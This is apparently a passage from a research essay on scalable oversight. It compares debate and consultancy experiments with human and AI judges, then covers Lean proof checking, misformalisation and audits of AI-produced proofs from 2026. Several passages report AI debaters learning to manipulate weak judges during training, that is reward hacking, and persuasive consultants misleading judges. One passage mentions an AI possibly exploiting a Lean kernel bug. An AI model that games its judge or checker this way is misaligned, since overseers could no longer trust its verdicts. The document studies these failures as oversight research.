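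Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work on doubly-efficient debate leaves open whether its theorems can cover a person who answers some questions incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues contrast these theorems with their own method of questioning one AI, which assumes a limit on how often the person makes a mistake in a check. A similar limit would help in a debate only if it applied to the worst question that either AI could steer the debate to.

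AIs may learn to exploit judges without anyone intending it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training with a weak AI judge on mathematical problems, and concludes that debaters learn to manipulate the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. Limiting the critic's statements to 150 words or fewer prevented this, but also left less room to explain subtle errors. The judge often had to derive a result independently, which is much harder than confirming an error in one place and removes part of the advantage the theory predicts.

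One possible remedy is a jury that decides by majority. If five people each have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If one juror misread the handwriting, the jury would still reach the right total.

A jury can be less accurate than one person when most people share the same mistake. In the third experiment by Evans and colleagues, students accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. If five people each independently had a 67% chance of accepting such an argument, the majority would accept it about 80% of the time. A majority of 101 people would almost always accept it. Asking more people protects against individual slips, but correcting a shared misconception requires people who don't have it, such as a logician for an invalid syllogism.

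*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that human judges who cited physical or other concrete evidence for their decisions tended to be more accurate, although the sample was small and some cases were harder than others. If the pattern holds, a debate that ends with the manager looking at an invoice is safer than one that ends with a general question about whether a step seems reasonable.

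## Experiments with judges who have the premises and judges who lack them

Since 2022, researchers have run debates and consultancies on questions with known answers and counted how often the judge picks the right answer. In many of these experiments, the judge could not see the text that settled the question, unlike the manager, who has the contract and the ledger. In others, the judge had the whole problem but was bad at solving it. In still others, the judge lacked the facts and had no trustworthy source for them. Judges were right almost 90% of the time in some debates and only slightly more than half the time in others, and differences in what they had at the start probably explain much of that gap.

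### Judges who see only quotations from a text

Much of the early work used QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates on it, with people as debaters and judges. According to Kenton and colleagues, these debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023. They asked about science-fiction stories, choosing questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. The judge saw the question and two possible answers, but not the story. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software highlighted the quotes so the judge knew they were genuine.

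The judge decided when to stop and received a score of log₂ p − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who stopped at once and said 50% scored −1. A judge who asked for four extra rounds and reached 90% on the right answer scored about −0.35. Extra rounds improved the score only if they raised p enough to offset the penalty of 0.05 per round.

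The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of the errors in consultancy to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote what a dishonest debater leaves out, but in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or passage. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

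A verified quotation gives a judge a premise they lacked. Suppose the manager had never seen the contract and the AI claimed that it excludes returned crates from the count. The manager would have only the AI's word for this until a program found the words "not counting returned crates" in the file. The manager would then know that the contract contains those words, but not whether another, unquoted clause brings some returned crates back into the count.

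Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters and had a program mark each quotation as verified or unverified. Each debate lasted three rounds and contained at most 900 words. They recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21 after a test, based on how well they explained their verdicts and agreed with each other. The table shows the share of questions that judges answered correctly.

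| Judges | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story, no debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

QuALITY reports the 89% for people tested on a wider set of hard questions. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so they expect people with the story to score above 89% on these. Human judges who saw only a few quotations came fairly close to that level. AI judges scored about 17 points lower than they could with the whole story.

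Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and using the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. Judges became less accurate with more persuasive consultants but more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. An AI that learns to win an overseer's approval with no other AI arguing against it may therefore become harder to oversee.

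The quotations may have helped these judges more than the exchange of objections did. Kenton and colleagues point to a test by Khan and colleagues in which judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, and to their finding that more rounds did not raise accuracy.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports similar evidence from another hidden-text experiment. Judges who heard a single consultant were right 68% of the time. Accuracy rose to 72% when the experimenters ran a separate consultancy for each answer and compared how strong the two cases seemed. It reached 75% when the judge read both consultants' speeches together, although neither consultant replied to the other. Training the AIs to win debates raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training consultants to persuade did not improve it.

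If much of debate's benefit comes from showing the judge parts of a hidden text, debate should help less when a manager already has the contract. Kenton and colleagues' experiments support this. In three tasks, they hid the source text from the AI judges, and all but the weakest judge did better with debate than without it. But all the judges did best when they got the whole text and no debate.

### Judges who have the whole problem

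Kenton and colleagues also tested AI judges on five tasks with no hidden text, including school mathematics, logic and difficult science questions. They used 128 questions from each task, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. Debate again beat consultancy, but it had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. With a debate, GPT-3.5 did better, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B did worse, perhaps because it was too weak to learn from the debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself, which had no information that it lacked.

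In one of these tasks, PrOntoQA, the judge holds every premise, as the manager does. Each question lists statements such as "Fae is a cat" and asks whether another statement, such as "Fae is not herbivorous", follows from them. One debater defends a correct chain of reasoning, and the other defends a version with some statements negated. Kenton and colleagues read 12 of these debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong side. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw.

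The 12 debates from Kenton and colleagues show that a judge can have all of the premises and a correct objection and still reject the objection. This counts against Paul Christiano's view that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone reports it, at least for an AI judge from 2024. Kenton and colleagues picked only debates that had gone wrong, so the 12 debates can't show how often such failures happen.

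Elasky and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2026 with much newer models, using 976 programming problems and the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles. A proposer answers the problem and argues for its answer, and a critic based on the same model agrees or disagrees. A weaker judge, which can see the whole problem, then decides whether the answer is correct. Their version of consultancy leaves out the critic, but the proposer still defends the answer it chose, so the experimenters never make it argue against its own answer.

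The experiments scored judges by macro-F1 rather than accuracy, because a judge can have high accuracy without detecting any errors. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, a judge who accepts all of them is right 70% of the time. Macro-F1 averages separate scores for correct and incorrect answers, so this judge gets only 41 out of 100.

The table shows how much debate changed each judge's score compared with consultancy. For the correct verdicts, Elasky and colleagues also recorded how often the judge had checked the answer for itself.

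| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in score | Judge checks in consultancy | Judge checks in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
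| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge still checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked less often once it had a critic. The size of the gain for Qwen3.5-35B depends on how the researchers worded the judge's instructions, and they consider the lower figure more reliable.

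The two judges that gained nothing had all the information they needed to test the critic's claims, but often just summarised them. A judge that takes an objection on trust adds a premise it doesn't hold, even if it could have checked the objection. A manager with the contract on the desk could make the same mistake by accepting the second AI's objection to step 4,212 without reading that step.

Elasky and colleagues can't say which of the two conditions matters more, because both held in three pairings and both failed in two. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. Where debate helped, the judges scored within about 3 points of the critic. This suggests that an overseer who relies on a critic to find errors will be about as reliable as the critic.

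Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct answers about as often as before. The critic's first statement produced nearly all of this gain, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. An overseer who only needs a verdict could therefore ask for a single independent critique.

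In the same experiments, the models were modestly better at checking answers than at finding them. Elasky and colleagues report that the debater models solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but were right 76% to 91% of the time when they judged whether an answer was correct. A checker that accepted every answer from the same model would already be right about 60% to 74% of the time, so only the accuracy above that baseline is an advantage for checking.

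Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added a mathematics task in a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and concluded that debate helps once the judge passes a capability threshold. Their earlier paper found that the judge's raw ability did not predict the result. The results in the table are consistent with a threshold on the programming problems, where only the strongest judge benefited. But Gemini 3 Flash benefited on puzzles even though it could solve only one in eight of them, so any threshold probably depends more on the judge's ability to follow and test an objection than on its ability to solve the problem.

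### Training against a weak judge

Those experiments used models that were already trained. Training raises a further problem, because an AI rewarded by a judge can learn what the judge fails to notice. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* described training a single AI on mathematics problems with rewards from an AI judge. The rewards kept rising, but the AI's true accuracy soon peaked and fell. Training with debate could reduce this problem.

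The paper behind the post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, also tests a weakened judge. The researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems alone. This judge benefited more than the normal one from extra rounds of debate. But when it saw only a solution and one critique, its verdicts were much less robust during training than the normal judge's.

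Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, which used a weaker AI as the judge. Training through debate made the AI being trained more accurate at mathematics, even though the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Better answers therefore don't show that the judge has become better at checking them. If a critic learns to attack every solution convincingly, the proposer may still improve by writing better solutions, but the judge will reject correct ones too.

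Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from later rebuttals, but extra rounds did help the weakened judge. Both results can be right, because training gives debaters time to find tricks that a later round can expose, and a judge that can't work through the problem relies more on what the debaters tell it.

### Judges who lack the facts and have no source to quote

Carro and colleagues (2026) tested human judges who had neither the relevant facts nor a text the debaters could quote. In one example, the judge had to decide whether the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, achieved a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy or failed to sustain any fusion at all. Each debater, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5, had three turns of up to 100 words. The judge could look for inconsistencies but had to rely on the debaters for the facts.

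The study has 507 human judgements across five conditions. Each participant saw only one debate or consultancy and gave an answer before and after it. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while in consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Consultancy still made people more confident, so a manager who questions only one AI may gain confidence without gaining accuracy.

The evidence for debate is weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 92 coin tosses would give 53 or more heads about 9% of the time. These judges also started below chance, so some would have improved just by guessing again, while the consultancy group started at about 50% and could not gain that way. After the intervention, the two groups differed by 9 points. A gap that large would appear about one time in four even if debate and consultancy worked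 equally well.

Other results from the study point the same way but are also uncertain. Another group of people judged debates before discussing them together, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63%, but this gain was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. When the researchers combined the independent verdicts of small groups by vote, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Confident judges were right somewhat more often. Among all the people who had read debates, 61% were right, compared with 75% of those who reported at least 85% confidence, who made just over a quarter of the judgements.

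Unlike the people in the study, the AI judges had probably seen many of the facts in training. The table shows how often some of these judges were right before and after a debate.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

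Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why most of these models gained so little. Gemma seems to have had many of the answers right before the debaters persuaded it to change them, and it ended no better than chance.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests another way to help judges who lack expertise. Two AIs that start with different answers to an expert-level question can look for the exact point where they disagree and change their answers. Weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% of the time with debate, in which both AIs had to keep defending their first answers.

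This improvement depends on trusting the AIs to follow instructions and reason reliably. The method's mathematical analysis also assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer the AIs agree on, so in that analysis the judge's own ability matters little when they usually agree. The judge may therefore be right more often without having checked any more of the reasoning. If both AIs wrongly settled on hydrogen as the cause of the cracked bolts, the manager would probably accept that answer too.

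### Comparing judges who start from different places

Ranking these experiments by how much debate improved the judge's accuracy can be misleading, because the judges had different amounts of room to improve. A judge who starts at 93% can gain at most 7 points, while one who starts at 48% can gain up to 52. Such a ranking makes debate seem to work much better for judges who lack the premises, and makes checking a derivation from held premises seem to be the harder task.

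In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised the human judges' accuracy by 16 percentage points, to 58%, and GPT-5.2's by fewer than 6, to 90%. It removed about 28% of the human judges' errors and about 37% of GPT-5.2's. An overseer needs the final accuracy to decide whether to rely on a verdict, and the gain to judge whether the debate was worth running.

The unaided judge's task also differs between experiments. With a hidden story, the judge sees only the question and is mostly guessing, whereas with a mathematics problem the judge has all of the premises and does the whole task. Comparing debate with an unaided judge therefore tests whether debate beats guessing in the story experiments, and whether it beats the judge's own reasoning in the mathematics experiments. In the story experiments, the judges most like a manager who has the contract are those who read the whole story. AI judges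 did much better with the story (92.5%) than with a debate about it (76%).

The choice of questions exaggerates this advantage. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, so a judge with the story was almost certain to do well. The programming problems and grid puzzles were not filtered this way, and many remain hard for a judge who can see everything. The manager's twelve-step derivation is like the story questions, because reading the documents is nearly enough to check it, while the ten-thousand-step derivation is more like the puzzles.

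Consultancy is an unstable baseline too. Michael et al., Khan et al. and Carro et al. each made the consultant defend the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 50%. Kenton et al. also let the consultant choose its side. On tasks without a hidden text, it chose the right answer 84% of the time, so a judge could score 84% by always agreeing.

With this more realistic consultant, the judge was about as likely to be persuaded when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent challenged the AI's choice, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often but accepted somewhat fewer right ones. Whether debate is worthwhile depends on how often the AI errs and how much harm an error does. A manager who could lose $40,000 by accepting a bad derivation, but only an hour by rejecting a good one, would usually choose debate.

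In another experiment, Carro and colleagues showed AI judges the same debates but gave them either a true or a false general belief beforehand. For example, a judge told that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft would naturally reject the claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The judge uses the general belief as a premise when reasoning about the particular claim.

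After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 93% of the time when it started with the true belief and 8% of the time when it started with the false one. The debates had slightly widened this gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy when it started with the false belief rose from 4% to 20%. These judges may have been acting out their assigned views, since their instructions told them to answer from those perspectives as well as to change their minds for strong reasons. If people behave at all similarly, however, a false premise the overseer holds can do more damage than a premise they know they lack.

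None of these experiments gave the same derivation to judges who held its premises and judges who did not. In Khan and colleagues' study, the judges who got the whole story saw no debate. In Kenton and colleagues' hidden-text tasks, judges either got the whole text without a debate or saw a debate with only the passages the debaters quoted. Carro and colleagues changed what the judges believed, which is different from giving them the means to check a premise.

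In a direct test, one group could receive a contract, a ledger and a twelve-step derivation, while a second group received only the derivation. A third group would receive only the contract and ledger, to show how well people can do without the AI. Some copies of the derivation would contain an invalid step, and others would misstate a clause of the contract. Since a step's validity does not depend on whether its premises are true, the second group could in principle find the invalid step as well as the first group could, but would have no way to notice the misstated clause.

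## Leaving the steps to a proof checker

If the derivation in such a test were written in a formal language, a proof assistant could find the invalid step without anyone reading the derivation, but it would also miss the misstated clause. An overseer who uses a proof assistant still has to check what the formal text means. In 2026, AI systems produced formal proofs of famous conjectures, and checking what the formal text meant took mathematicians anywhere from a day to more than a month.

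### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. Once the manager has turned the contract and the ledger into numbers, the twelve-step derivation fits on one line of Lean:

```
theorem payment_not_due : ¬ (210 + 180 + 130 - 35 ≥ 500) := by decide
```

The statement, between the colon and the `:=`, is that the count is not 500 or more. The proof comes after the `:=`. Here `decide` is a tactic, a program that tries to construct a proof, in this case by working out the sum. A tactic can use any method to search for a proof, because nobody has to trust it. Its output is a proof term, which records the rule and the earlier results behind every step of the derivation.

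A small program called the kernel then checks the proof term. As The Indian Express explains, proof assistants rely on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which relates statements to types and proofs to programs. A type is a kind of data, such as whole numbers or text. Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof of it as an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the claimed type, which computers routinely do for ordinary programs.

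Most statements also need definitions. Lean's users have built a shared library, Mathlib, whose definitions of standard notions the community reviews. In a list of unsolved problems, the American Institute of Mathematics uses one of them in this line:

```
theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

`RiemannHypothesis` is Mathlib's name for the full statement of the hypothesis. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for parts that authors have not proved yet, and it lets the code compile with the result assumed. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that one placeholder in an intermediate result also lets everything built on that result compile.

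Anyone can catch this by asking Lean to list the axioms behind a theorem, which are the statements it accepts without proof. Mathlib needs only three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third lets a proof treat related objects as equal, as 1:00 and 13:00 are on a clock face. If the list contains anything else, the author has assumed something extra.

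For the six-year contract, the statement to prove would include the ledger entries and clauses as hypotheses, so it would have the form "if these crates arrived on these dates, and the contract has these rules, the payment is not due." The checker would reject the line about hydrogen in the steel as a proof step, because no rule derives it from earlier lines. The AI would have to declare it as a hypothesis or an axiom, where the manager could see it.

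The manager also has to trust the kernel. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, says that people found very few serious bugs in its kernel for many years. AI models then became very good at finding bugs, he says, and a short spike of discoveries followed in 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI try this unless somebody asked it to.

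Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several kernels by different programmers. The project's overview, Lean (2026), lists kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and notes that a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug. Using several kernels works well if their bugs are independent, but they all implement the same logic, so a flaw in it could affect every one. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes the kernel written in Lean and notes that people can formally verify such a program. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is sound.

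Any step of a prose derivation might be wrong. Once proof checkers have accepted a formal version, a step can be wrong only if every checker has a flaw that affects this proof. But formalizing adds the risk that the formal statement may not mean what the overseer thinks it means.

### Why no formal check can settle what a statement means

Suppose the AI translates "at least 500 crates" as "more than 500 crates". If exactly 500 crates count, Lean will accept a proof that the $40,000 is not due, although the builder owes it. This is a misformalisation, a formal statement whose meaning differs from that of the informal claim. In a discussion on the forum Lean Zulip (2025), a user distinguished it from tricking Lean into accepting a contradiction. Better kernels can prevent such tricks but not misformalisation.

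The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that formal verification can establish only relations between formal objects, so it cannot establish that a formal object correctly represents something outside the formal system. Fetzer was writing about programs and the physical machines that run them. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) applies his argument to mathematical questions, whose meaning mathematicians pass on through papers, examples and usage.

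Suppose a manager wants a computer to check that a formal sentence matches a contract. Somebody first has to write the contract's meaning in a formal language. The computer can then compare the two formal texts, but the manager still doesn't know whether the new one matches the contract. Adding a third text leaves the same question, so at some point somebody has to read a formal text and judge that it means the right thing.

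Kallel and El Louadi conclude that no machine can do this job even in principle. That goes further than Fetzer's argument, which shows that no formal proof can establish the match. A language model can read the English contract and the Lean code and compare them, much as a lawyer who knew Lean would. Like the lawyer's verdict, the model's would not be a proof and could be wrong.

Formal tests can also expose a bad translation. The manager knows that the payment is due if exactly 500 crates count. If Lean can prove from the AI's version of the contract that the payment is not due in that case, the AI's version is wrong. A translation can pass a few such tests and still be wrong, and the manager has to know the correct answer to each test.

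Some mistakes are much harder to see than writing "more than" for "at least". Kallel and El Louadi give an example from Flyspeck, which took about 20 years of human work to formally prove Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. One result bounded the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, for some number c. In 2017, Scharf pointed out that the result allowed a different c for each packing, whereas the intended claim needs a single c for all of them.

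### How often experts get formal statements wrong

For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months translating the main results of 50 papers into Lean by hand. They translated only the statements, used Mathlib's definitions wherever they could, and reviewed every statement in depth. They then had two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, look for errors in three rounds of audits.

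The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements, or 22%. For another 7 papers, the formal statement matched the paper, but the published theorem lacked an assumption and was false as written. One of these theorems bounds a quantity above by a multiple of the logarithm of a number ℓ. The bound fails when ℓ is 1, because the logarithm is 0 but the quantity is positive. The authors had meant ℓ to be at least 2. For the remaining 32 papers, the audits found nothing mathematically significant.

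The translators were experienced and careful, and their cases were fairly easy. They had rated all 207 eligible papers by how hard the main result would be to state in Lean, and 36 of the 50 they translated were in the easiest of five groups. Statements that need many new definitions may well have more errors.

Another collection, FormalConjectures, consists mostly of open problems. Browning and colleagues report that by 2 October 2026 its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations into a repository of 3,604 statements, about one fix for every seven statements. The actual error rate may differ, because one statement can need several fixes and nobody can count the errors that remain.

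In the AI audits, the models found errors that expert reviewers had missed and that people then confirmed. This is good evidence against the view that only people can judge what a formal statement means. The audits cannot rule out remaining errors, because the models may share blind spots. Browning and colleagues know of no further misformalisations found since they released the statements in August.

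Proofs of the statements provide another partial check. By 2 October, teams had submitted accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50. Those 40 statements are therefore true as written, which rules out any mistranslation that made them false. This check would miss a mistranslation that made a theorem weaker than the original.

### A counterexample that people could read

The first of three major AI results in 2026 reached mathematicians as an ordinary argument. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n raised to a fixed power above 1.

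On the same day, mathematicians including Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and Will Sawin posted a short version that they had checked themselves. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists nine authors for this version. They rewrote the argument so that other mathematicians could follow it and traced its main ideas to earlier work in number theory. Sawin later worked out an explicit value for the improvement, and Gowers said he would recommend the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

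Nobody has seriously disputed the counterexample since, and Liu reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos independently found a slightly weaker one. The mathematicians who checked the original counterexample did not need a proof assistant because they already held the premises and the argument was short enough to read.

### Ten results and a disputed definition

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results, this time all with Lean proofs. The proofs contained no placeholders and used only the three standard axioms. OpenAI put the statements in separate files so that people could read them without the proofs. Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 MB of proofs and 55.6 KB of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1.

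The statement files were short but hard to read. They contained 218 definitions of their own, including some for notions that Mathlib might have supplied. A reader therefore had to compare each one with the standard definition to know what the theorems meant. One theorem, about the difficulty of a problem used in cryptography, came with its own definition of NP. OpenAI describes the whole project in its records as "agent-reviewed". A person may have read the statements, but there is no record of an expert checking them.

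The problem involved Connes's rigidity conjecture. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can use a group to build its von Neumann algebra, which usually loses much of the information about the group. Alain Connes conjectured that for certain groups the algebra still determines the group. OpenAI's model produced a claimed construction of infinitely many different groups of this kind that all have the same algebra.

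Within a day, a critique claimed that the groups did not meet one of the conjecture's conditions. The condition requires that, for every element g other than the identity, the elements hgh⁻¹ form an infinite set as h runs through the group. A mathematician at OpenAI rejected the critique, others found an apparent mistake in it, and its text looked machine-written. Some participants asked language models which side was right. When Kallel and El Louadi looked at the dispute four weeks later, they found no public record that a specialist had read the 223-line statement and explained what it meant.

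Kallel and El Louadi note that the Lean statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. They think reading the statement still cannot settle the dispute, because the critics doubted whether a supporting argument applied to these groups. This seems mistaken. If the statement includes the claim that the groups meet the condition, and the kernel has correctly accepted a complete proof, then the groups meet it. If the supporting argument does not apply to them, the fault is in the written paper, not in the Lean proof.

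The file's other definitions are a better reason for doubt. The file has 22 definitions of its own, including one for property (T), which some groups have. That definition considers only some of the spaces on which a group can act, and the kernel cannot check whether this changes the meaning of the conjecture. A specialist in von Neumann algebras who also reads Lean could probably find out, but few people have both skills.

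*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that Zhou later independently constructed two different groups with the same algebra, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. If Zhou's argument is right, the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's definitions are wrong. Zhou's work does not confirm OpenAI's stronger claim that there are infinitely many such groups.

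Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result. That finding is limited, because three of the results had only one assessment each and some reviewers accepted parts of the argument without rederiving them. One reviewer of the eighth result, about the volume of certain geometric shapes, found several steps too compressed to check and asked for a major revision.

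The audit also caught a reviewer's mistake. In an early report, the reviewer wrote that a formula in the sixth result had success and failure reversed. The paper's formula marked failure with a bar over one symbol, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the project withdrew the objection after someone looked at the original.

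### Papers without a complete formal check

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, far more than mathematicians could work through as they had the counterexample in May. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because a sign error in one had invalidated its argument and a construction that the other two used. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI had formalised 300 of the remaining 719 main results (about 42%) in Lean.

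Liu helped develop OSVerify, a system that looks for errors in ordinary mathematical writing. One AI agent splits a proof into parts and proposes possible errors, and another judges whether each error is real and, if so, whether it is minor or substantial. Liu reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, that experts confirmed the mistakes, and that OpenAI's own review had missed them. The main conclusions held after revision.

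The developers chose these examples, so eleven out of eleven is not an error rate for the whole release. Liu also reports controlled tests with a deliberately weak model. On attempted solutions to research problems, OSVerify rejected 58% of the invalid ones and passed the rest, while a majority vote of 16 AI judgements rejected 36%. Each method was allowed to wrongly reject at most 5% of the valid solutions, which meant one out of 35.

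In another case, Liu and two colleagues had an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture in number theory. Leading AI models checked an early draft in twelve rounds and found no error, but OSVerify then found one. An overseer should therefore not be very reassured when an AI reads a long informal proof and reports no problems.

A Lean proof doesn't necessarily remove such errors from the accompanying paper. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen objected in a preprint that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the paper. If they are right, the Lean theorem may still be correct, but checking it gives readers no evidence about the paper's argument.

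Liu says critics also questioned whether the formal Navier–Stokes statement meant the same as the informal one. A mismatch would be more serious. A similar problem may affect some of the October manuscripts. Cosme Llópez (2026) writes in *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* that some of their formalisations appear to prove weaker results than the papers claim.

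### Seventeen million lines and one definition

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that every complex number at which the zeta function equals zero has a real part of 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The zeta function is closely connected to the prime numbers.

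Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean proof, but no conventional paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts the proof at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 24 working years to read it. The independent kernel nanoda checked it in less than 28 minutes, and con-leche took a little over three minutes.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed this joint statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and several checkers had accepted an exported copy of the proof, which could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

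The proof uses the definition of the hypothesis in the standard library, Mathlib. To confirm this, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and drawing only on Mathlib, and two programs checked that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved. Loeffler and Stoll had described the formal statement more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). People had therefore written and examined the definition before this proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

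This explains why the community could reach a verdict in a day, while the dispute over Connes's conjecture lasted weeks. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the Riemann files total about 239 million bytes, eleven times the size of OpenAI's ten proofs together. But almost none of that text affects what the theorem means. It doesn't matter how strange a definition is if it appears only inside a proof, because the kernel still checks every step that uses it, so people have to examine only the definitions that the statement depends on.

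Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a log of his own checks. He confirmed that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. He also checked whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a useful test of the definition. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), his rerun of the whole export through Lean's official kernel was still running on 22 November, but the independent checkers had already accepted the export.

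The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis about the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, but not every function to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing does not mean the institute doubts the proof.

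Few overseers will have a definition as well tested as this one. Browning and colleagues found that Mathlib lacks the concepts needed even to state theorems in several large areas of mathematics. The manager has no library of reviewed definitions for "arrive", "returned" or "by 30 June". An AI that formalised the contract would have to write its own definitions, and the manager would have to check them, as specialists had to check OpenAI's 22 definitions.

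### Knowing that a result is proved and understanding why

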